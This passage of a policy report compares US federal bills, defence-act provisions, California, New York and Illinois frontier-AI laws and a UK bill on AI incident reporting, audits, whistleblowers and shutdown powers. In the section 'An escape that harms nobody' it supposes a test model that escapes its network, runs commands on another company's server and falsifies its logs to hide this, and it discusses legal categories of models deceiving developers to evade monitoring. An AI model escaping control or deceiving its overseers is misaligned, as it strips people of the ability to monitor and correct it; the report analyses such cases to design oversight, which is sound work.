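Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy an unreleased one, until that department had its staff and rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* puts the House bill's threshold at 10²⁵ operations, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The pause would therefore cover systems well below today's frontier. It might even stop a company from retraining a public model to fix a weakness, unless the bill makes an exception.

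Afterwards, companies would need federal approval before deployment, and the department could order them to disconnect a system from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Individuals who recklessly broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Officials' interpretation of this provision would largely determine whether it covered models already on sale.

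Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it had little chance in a Republican Congress struggling to agree on milder rules. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Congress to confront superintelligence, said it preferred "a more measured approach". Both versions remain in committee, as does a moratorium on new data centres that Sanders proposed in March. He plans to reintroduce the ban in January.

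### What passed inside the defence acts

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year to set policy for the armed forces, and members attach many smaller measures to it. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Its most relevant section, 1535, required the defence secretary to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026.

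The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which must meet at least quarterly. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), a database copy of the text, lists the committee's first duty as "formulating a proactive policy" for systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence. The committee must also forecast where the technology is heading, study what adversaries may do with it, and plan how people can override AI in military use. A report, with a public version, is due by 31 January 2027, and the section expires at the end of 2027.

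The section assigns early warning work to named officials and sets a deadline, but the work serves the Pentagon. It does not require the committee to plan for an AI emergency in a hospital or a power grid, and it places no duty on developers. Whether the committee has met is unconfirmed.

Section 1533 creates a Pentagon team to set standards for the AI models the department buys and develops. An assessment of the department's major systems is due by 2028. According to Lawfare, Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. This requirement meets part of the request by Wasil and colleagues for early security around model weights.

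There is a little evidence on who influenced these sections. The advocacy group ARI claims in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that it helped section 1533 survive the final negotiations between the two chambers, but this is weak evidence because an advocacy group has reason to claim such credit.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027 was not yet law on 4 December 2026. By mid-October it had passed the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A dispute over defence spending then held up the final text, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's future as uncertain. Leaders of both parties in the House want the act to restrict chip exports to China. It is unconfirmed whether the final text will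 contain any new duty to prepare for AI emergencies.

### Attempts to override state laws

While these bills were pending, Republicans in Congress and the White House tried to stop states from making their own AI rules. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. This is the only recorded floor vote on any proposal in this section.

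Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override some state laws. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has this power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

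Industry argues for a single rulebook on grounds of cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. A better argument is that one good federal reporting duty would be simpler than several state ones, but Congress would have to pass the duty as well as the override.

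Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state rules on model development for three years in return for federal ones. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act narrowed the block to state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed minimum federal standards that would leave stricter state laws in force.

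As of December 2026, no federal statute overrode the state laws, and the main pressure on them came from lawsuits and funding threats under the order. Democrats won both chambers in November, so a bill that only cancels stronger state rules now looks unlikely to pass.

### Breadth and progress

Narrow bills did not clearly advance further than broad ones. The whistleblower bill has supporters in both parties and would require little of the government, yet it has been in committee longer than the Kill Switch Act or the Sanders-Casar ban. The main exception is the bill to write CAISI into law, which a House committee considered.

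The steering committee is a better comparison because Congress considered nearly the same content both as a separate bill and as part of the NDAA. Congress Docket's *S. 2604* shows that a senator introduced the separate bill on 31 July 2025, with the same deadline and the same two leaders as the NDAA version, which became law less than five months later. Much of the difference in outcome therefore came from which bill carried the proposal, though sponsors often file separate bills in order to attach them to a larger one. Being part of a large bill does not guarantee passage, as the moratorium's defeat shows. The provisions that survived in the NDAA placed duties on officials, so companies had little reason to fight them.

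### Scores on 4 December 2026

Attempts to override state laws have no preparedness function but use the same scale.

| Bill or provision | Function | Highest point reached | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney group's bill, 2024 | Monitoring | Formally proposed | Lapsed |
| Hawley-Blumenthal testing programme | Monitoring | Formally proposed | Pending |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Incident reporting | Formally proposed | Pending |
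| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | Incident reporting | Formally proposed | Pending |
| Kill Switch Act: reports within 15 days | Incident reporting | Formally proposed | Pending |
| Kill Switch Act: orders to restrict or shut down | Halting authority | Formally proposed | Pending |
| FRONTIER Act: frameworks and audits | Monitoring | Formally proposed | Pending; under revision |
| FRONTIER Act: incident reports | Incident reporting | Formally proposed | Pending; under revision |
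| FRONTIER Act: emergency orders | Halting authority | Formally proposed | Pending; under revision |
| Sanders-Casar pause, ban and shutdown orders | Halting authority | Formally proposed | Pending |
| Sanders's data centre moratorium | Halting authority | Formally proposed | Pending |
| NDAA 2026: steering committee | Early warning | Enacted in law | In force; report due 31 January 2027 |
| NDAA 2026: Pentagon model assessment | Monitoring | Enacted in law | In force |
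| NDAA 2026: guidance against theft and sabotage | None of the five | Enacted in law | In force |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | None | Refused, 99 to 1 | None |
| Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws | None | Ordered by the executive | In force |
| FRONTIER Act: override of state laws | None | Formally proposed | Pending; a weaker version drafted |

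## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

While Congress left its AI bills in committee, three states passed laws on frontier AI. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require developers to report serious incidents to state officials, and none lets an official order a company to stop a model. California and New York had both considered stricter drafts, but legislators and governors removed some of the duties.

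### SB 1047 and the veto of 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in February 2024. The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Before training such a model, a developer needed, among other things, a written safety and security protocol and the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown".

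A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy under the developer's control. It would not have stopped a stolen copy running elsewhere. The developer would have decided when to carry out a shutdown, following conditions set out in its own protocol. The bill would have required developers to have the ability to shut a model down but gave no official the power to use it, although the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

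The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. It would have required them to get a yearly independent audit from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to identify certain customers and be able to cut them off. The bill would have protected whistleblowers as well.

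The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047*, opens with a warning from current and former employees of frontier AI companies about dangers that included loss of control. After amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI, and Google and Meta opposed it too. The bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to Wikipedia's article on the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

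In his veto message, Newsom wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system would be used in a high-risk setting, make critical decisions or handle sensitive data. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence. He did not single out the shutdown requirement.

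These reasons only partly explain Newsom's veto of SB 1047, because the law he signed a year later has most of the features he criticised. It uses the same computing threshold, though it adds a revenue test for most duties. Like SB 1047, it does not cover small specialised models or separate high-risk uses from harmless ones. The two bills differ more in what they require companies to do. His criticism of computing thresholds is still fair, though the thresholds will cover more models over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

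### From the expert report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists the group's near-term priorities as transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The group also recommended third-party assessments. One version of Wiener's new bill, SB 53, would have required all four. Audits would not have started until 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*.

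Legislators then cut the bill back. *SB 53* (2025), the committee's later analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns".

| Subject | Earlier draft of SB 53 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party assessment | Yearly independent audits from 2030 | No audit; companies describe how they use outside assessors |
| Incident reporting | Certain categories also covered incidents that caused no harm | Three of the four categories require harm |
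| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Transparency about models used internally | Public risk assessments | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Changing who is covered | The attorney general could issue regulations | A state department recommends changes to the legislature |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

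The enacted law reflects all four recommendations to some degree, but it reduces third-party assessment to little more than a disclosure. The removal of incidents without harm is arguably a more serious loss for emergency preparedness, because near misses often reveal a danger before anyone is hurt.

The advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Anthropic supported it, along with labour and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet were opposed unless legislators amended it. The committee warned that these positions might be out of date, because the latest amendments had appeared only the week before.

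Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and called it a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law's findings name the working group and its report, so the evidence of that report's influence is graded as citation. The findings name none of the eight think tank reports. CLTR's 2025 report and the CNAS paper came out after Newsom signed the law, so neither could have shaped the text.

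### What SB 53 requires

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers two groups of companies. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

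Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about each new model. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

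This last duty covers models that a company never releases, like the one in Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario. But the company writes the summary itself, and three months between summaries is a long time if each generation of models is speeding up research on the next.

A catastrophic risk has the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage, and the harm must come from a single incident. The model must have helped someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evaded control. A "critical safety incident" is any of these:

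- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

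Under the injury requirement, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft to California unless someone was hurt as a result. Stolen weights are one of the three emergencies Wasil and colleagues describe, and a report made only after an injury would come too late to give the most useful warning.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates California's response to disasters. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The office must review each report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. From 2027 it must also produce a yearly anonymised summary. The law gives the office no power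 to direct the developer's response.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. That maximum is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" group. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the reporting rule without facing this fine.

The whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop these employees from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and may not punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

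Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, recover legal fees and ask a court for temporary protection. If they show that their disclosure contributed to how they were treated, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. These protections are strong but cover only a small group of employees. An engineer outside that group who noticed something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of legal violations.

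### New York's bar on release

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, initially kept much more of SB 1047. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes.

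The ban covered more than sales, because "deploying" included a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could also ask a court for an injunction. New York thus came closer than any other state in this comparison to creating an authority to order a halt, though a judge would have made the decision. The act's weakness was that it did not define "unreasonable", so a developer might not have known whether it could lawfully release a model until a court ruled.

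The reporting duty was also broader than California's. Safety incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, the escape or theft of its weights, and a critical failure of its controls. An event counted even if nobody was hurt, as long as it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Developers had 72 hours to tell the attorney general and the state's homeland security division.

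Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original text of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating major changes to it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that a New York governor can sign a bill and have the legislature alter it afterwards through a "chapter amendment". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported on 27 March that Hochul had signed the amendment.

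| | As passed in June 2025 and signed in December | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Barred if the risk was unreasonable | Bar removed |
| Incidents without harm | Reportable if they showed increased risk | Reportable only in California's deception category |
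| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunctions | Available to the attorney general | No provision |

The original act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, on about 19 March. If Hochul signed the amendment as late as the press report suggests, the bar on release may have been in force for a few days. Either way, the bar's score is "enacted in law, revoked".

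The amendment also makes developers pay for the new office, which can write rules and ask for further information after an incident. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and must name three people whom officials can contact, a modest but practical help in an emergency. The statement registers the company without testing its models, so it is closer to the registration that Janjeva and colleagues wanted policymakers to explore than to a licence. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, in addition to any other penalty.

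New York's reporting clock is better designed than California's. It starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Hochul mentioned only the first trigger in her signing statement, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). Without the second, a company could have delayed its report by taking a long time to reach a conclusion.

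State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the sponsors, called the final RAISE Act "the strongest AI safety law in the country", according to TechCrunch's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support but asked for federal legislation. By then they could expect the text to be close to the California law, which would bind them from 1 January. Others in the industry remained hostile. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund that targeted the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores.

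Gounardes's description is fair on speed and oversight, because New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days and California has no dedicated office. It is less convincing on whistleblowers, because the final New York act doesn't protect them. MultiState notes that earlier drafts included whistleblower protections and third-party audits. The legislature removed both before passing the bill in June 2025, before Hochul began her negotiations.

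### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois became the third state to act when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. The law made Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Pritzker presented it as good for both growth and safety, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The bill had sponsors from both parties.

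The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version (the text as it left its first chamber), requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

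The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the section on safety frameworks and transparency, including its duty to follow its own framework. Zvi found that OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors lacked this check. The audit cannot show that the framework is adequate, so a company could pass by following a weak one. The bill does not make a model's release depend on the audit, and officials who request the auditor's report may receive a copy redacted by the company.

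The Illinois law lets a company choose its auditor, as the White House accord does, so the company can look for a more lenient one the following year. But the Illinois requirement is legally binding, while the accord is voluntary.

Much of the rest of the Illinois law follows California's and New York's. It defines a critical safety incident in nearly the same way, and developers have 72 hours to report one after learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms that reports go to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency.

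Illinois's engrossed bill also forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, but it creates no private right to sue, and its list of fines does not include one for retaliation. An employee fired for whistleblowing might therefore have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, whereas California's law lets employees sue directly.

Levi and colleagues call the three laws an emerging patchwork, a common complaint among companies that would prefer federal rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) instead emphasises their shared template of definitions and thresholds. This template weakens the complaint for incident reporting, because a company can largely assess an event once and send similar reports to four offices. All three laws also allow a designated federal standard to replace the state's reporting rules if it is at least substantially equivalent.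 Audits are a better example of an extra burden, because only Illinois requires them.

### The reporting rules compared

In the table, "California's four categories" refers to the four types of critical safety incident defined in SB 53. The maximum penalties apply only to large developers. The three laws that stand also require developers to notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

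| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | California's four categories | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE as passed | Critical harm, or specified events showing an increased risk of it | 72 hours from learning of the incident or having reason to believe in it | Attorney general; Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | $10 million, then $30 million | 90 days after becoming law; since repealed |
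| New York, RAISE as amended | California's four categories | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | California's four categories | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms the Illinois penalties and start date. New York's start date was unchanged when Public.Law last checked the statute on 24 October (*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, 2026).

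### An escape that harms nobody

Suppose that in February 2027 a developer is testing an unreleased model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The model finds a flaw in the test network, reaches the internet and runs commands on another company's server for an hour before engineers notice and shut it down. Nobody is hurt, nothing is damaged, and no model weights leave the developer's systems.

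Under SB 53, the developer would probably not have to report this. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control both require death or bodily injury, and the category for catastrophic risk doesn't apply because no such risk has materialised. The remaining category requires deception, and a model that simply used an open connection did not deceive anyone. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so the developer would probably not have to report it there either.

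If the model also falsified its activity logs so that its developer would not notice, this could be reportable. The developer would have to decide whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and whether the exemption for tests "designed to elicit this behavior" applied. A test of hacking skills is not obviously a test of deception, so the exemption should not apply, but a company's lawyers could argue that it does.

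| Text | Escape through a technical flaw | Escape with falsified logs |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | Probably within 72 hours | Probably within 72 hours |
| RAISE as passed | Probably within 72 hours | Probably within 72 hours |
| California, SB 53 | No report | Within 15 days, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| New York, RAISE as amended | No report | Within 72 hours, on the same condition, if the model has a link to New York |
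| Illinois, SB 315 | No report | Within 72 hours, on the same condition |

If the developer discovered the false logs and understood what they meant at noon on 1 February, its reports to New York and Illinois would be due by noon on 4 February and its report to California by 16 February. If this had happened in December 2026, only California's deadline would have applied.

New York's act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Crowell & Moring conclude that the three state laws reach effectively every major frontier developer, because users in those states can access their models. That is convincing for released models, but nobody outside the company can use an unreleased one. A developer that built and tested an unreleased model entirely in California could reasonably argue that New York's act does not apply to it.

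The stricter texts, SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, would probably have covered both versions of the escape. Both counted autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and critical failures of technical controls, but only if the event demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm. An escape onto someone else's server might well do that.

The federal guidance of October 2026 is voluntary, but its definition of a control incident fits the escape almost exactly, with or without deception. The binding state laws exclude an escape without deception. SB 53 allows California to designate a federal guidance document as a substitute for its own reporting rules, and a developer that opted in would then have to follow that document. The October guidance would qualify only if its reporting standards were at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

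Even if the company had no duty to report the escape, California's law would protect staff responsible for safety who told the attorney general about it, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe that it revealed a specific and substantial danger to the public. The state might then learn of the escape from one worried employee, which is roughly how the hotline that Wasil and colleagues proposed would have worked.

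### California's bills on auditors

Two other California bills dealt with who should check AI companies. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers that earned certification some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a state enrolment system for AI auditors. Both could make an audit requirement more credible, since there are few established AI auditors and no agreed way to judge their competence. Their outcome in September 2026 is unconfirmed.

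### Scores on 4 December 2026

A required off switch and a ban on release are listed under halting authority because they are the closest provisions in these laws, although neither is a power to order a halt. "Refused" includes duties that a governor vetoed or that legislators deleted from a bill before passing it.

| Duty | Function | Highest point reached | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: full shutdown capability | Halting authority | Refused | None |
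| SB 1047: bar on releasing dangerous models | Halting authority | Refused | None |
| SB 1047: yearly audits | Monitoring | Refused | None |
| SB 1047: incident reports within 72 hours | Incident reporting | Refused | None |
| SB 53: safety frameworks and model reports | Monitoring | Enacted in law | In force |
| SB 53: summaries of risk from internal use | Early warning | Enacted in law | In force |
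| SB 53: incident reports within 15 days | Incident reporting | Enacted in law | In force |
| SB 53: whistleblower protection | Incident reporting | Enacted in law | In force |
| SB 53: yearly audits from 2030 | Monitoring | Refused | None |
| RAISE: bar on releasing dangerous models | Halting authority | Enacted in law | Revoked |
| RAISE: reports of incidents without harm | Incident reporting | Enacted in law | Weakened; the deception category starts 1 January 2027 |
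| RAISE: reports of harmful incidents within 72 hours | Incident reporting | Enacted in law | Not yet in force |
| RAISE: safety frameworks and model reports | Monitoring | Enacted in law | Not yet in force |
| RAISE: disclosure statements and named contacts | Coordination | Enacted in law | Not yet in force |
| SB 315: incident reports within 72 hours | Incident reporting | Enacted in law | Not yet in force |
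| SB 315: whistleblower protection | Incident reporting | Enacted in law | Not yet in force |
| SB 315: safety frameworks | Monitoring | Enacted in law | Not yet in force; starts 2028 |
| SB 315: yearly independent audits | Monitoring | Enacted in law | Not yet in force; starts 2028 |
| SB 813: certification by private organisations | Monitoring | Formally proposed | Unconfirmed |
| AB 1405: enrolment of AI auditors | Monitoring | Formally proposed | Unconfirmed |

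## The British AI bill and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain's Labour Party promised a law on frontier AI in 2024, more than a year before California passed one. By 4 December 2026, the Labour government had not introduced the bill. MPs and peers tried instead to add AI measures to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (the Cyber Bill), which was already going through Parliament. Ministers rejected a proposed power to shut down AI systems, but in October they added a clause on incidents involving AI agents.

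### The promised AI bill

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech two weeks later, which set out its plans for legislation, the new government committed only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and its list of bills did not include one on AI. In November, Peter Kyle, then science secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the AI Safety Institute more independence.

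In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the AI bill, partly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. In June it reported that Kyle wanted a larger bill that also covered copyright, which would delay it until at least the next parliamentary session. When CLTR published its 34 proposals for the bill that September, the government had not released a text or set a date.

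No AI bill appeared when the next session began in May 2026. On 16 July, according to Parallel Parliament, a minister answered a Lords question about AI legislation by pointing to AISI's work and to a "regulation for growth Bill". The minister said the bill was meant to help Britain seize the opportunities of AI. Officials had also worked on compulsory testing before release, but the Guardian reported on 18 September that this work had lapsed before Andy Burnham became prime minister.

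The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was responsible for the promised AI bill, no longer exists, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport has taken over the Cyber Bill, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. In 2024 CLTR wanted the old department to have a stronger central function for AI incidents. Another department would now have to host it.

Burnham has moved some of the responsibility closer to himself. He gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table, which he said had "lifted the level of the conversation", according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). He also has an AI taskforce and will chair the new cabinet committee. These changes should help in an emergency that involves several departments. But the Cyber Bill, the nearest Britain has come to a law on AI incidents, now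 belongs to a department that also covers museums, broadcasting and sport.

### What the Cyber Bill covers

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025 to update the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. Those regulations require operators of essential services such as hospitals, power, water and transport to protect their computer systems. According to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*, the bill extends them to more organisations, including data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt and companies that manage other organisations' IT. The threshold is 10 megawatts for a data centre that serves only its owner.

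Regulators could also designate a company a "critical supplier" if it sells to one of these organisations and a disruption to its supply would probably have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. The bill requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

None of this was designed for AI developers. Two peers, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to one of the bill's definitions. According to their explanatory note, published by UK Parliament, the amendment was meant to find out whether the definition already covered large language models and AI agents. Peers often use such "probing" amendments to make a minister explain what a bill means.

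The campaign group PauseAI UK (2026) had told MPs in January that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would miss some of the most important AI failures. Regulators would judge an incident by how many people it affected, for how long and over how wide an area. If an AI system at one power company failed in a way nobody had seen before but caused little disruption, the company might not have to report it, and another company using the same model would then get no warning.

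PauseAI proposed requiring organisations that use AI in essential services to report new kinds of AI failure, including those where someone prevented the harm. The national team that receives cyber incident reports would then have 72 hours to pass the technical details to AISI. This comes close to the near-miss reporting that the think tanks wanted, though it would not directly bind AI developers.

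The group also objected that ministers would have to report on how the act was working only every five years. AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks models can do unaided was doubling every eight months. If that rate held, the length would grow about 180-fold between reports, compared with eightfold under the two-year interval PauseAI wanted.

PauseAI considered shutdown the most important gap in the bill, which did not require operators to be able to switch off a compromised AI system or run the service without it. An operator without a fallback might leave a dangerous system running to avoid a blackout.

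Campaigners brought *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, the 2023 report by Janjeva and colleagues, to MPs' attention by citing it in their evidence. However, a campaign group's reference is not enough for the "citation" grade of influence.

### Sobel's shutdown power

The most detailed British proposal for halting authority was Labour MP Alex Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter rules on AI, backed the amendment. By early June 2026 it had 11 cosponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives (including George Freeman, a former science minister), one Plaid Cymru MP and an independent.

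Under the amendment, ministers could make regulations giving themselves "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe all of the following:

- something had compromised the security or operation of a network or information system relevant to the bill
- the use or operation of an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, whether or not the AI was acting autonomously
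- the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk"

A catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House.

Data centres used to train or run AI would have had to install equipment for carrying out a shutdown, maintain a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. They could have resumed work after a shutdown only once they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Failing to meet these requirements would have been an offence. The exercises resemble the drills that Wasil and colleagues proposed, and the shutdown power resembles the emergency powers that CLTR proposed, but similar content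 is the only evidence of influence.

These preparations are arguably the most useful part of the amendment. A shutdown order is of little use if the operator doubts that the caller is a minister, or has never tried to isolate one customer's AI system from the others. The government could require the equipment and the exercises without taking the power to order shutdowns, so they get a separate score.

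Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that data centres would get as much notice as possible and could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. Sobel attached this right of challenge only to a second set of powers, for use when someone has broken the rules on preparation or may be about to. An official using these powers could close premises or turn systems off, and would explain the action to the operator afterwards. The court could then confirm, change or cancel the requirements, or order compensation.

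The amendment provides no special route to court for challenging the main emergency order. An operator could still ask for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a minister acted lawfully, but claimants rarely get compensation that way. Read literally, the amendment also sets a lower threshold for using the second set of powers, because a data centre that skipped an exercise could be closed without any emergency. Ministers could have corrected this in the regulations.

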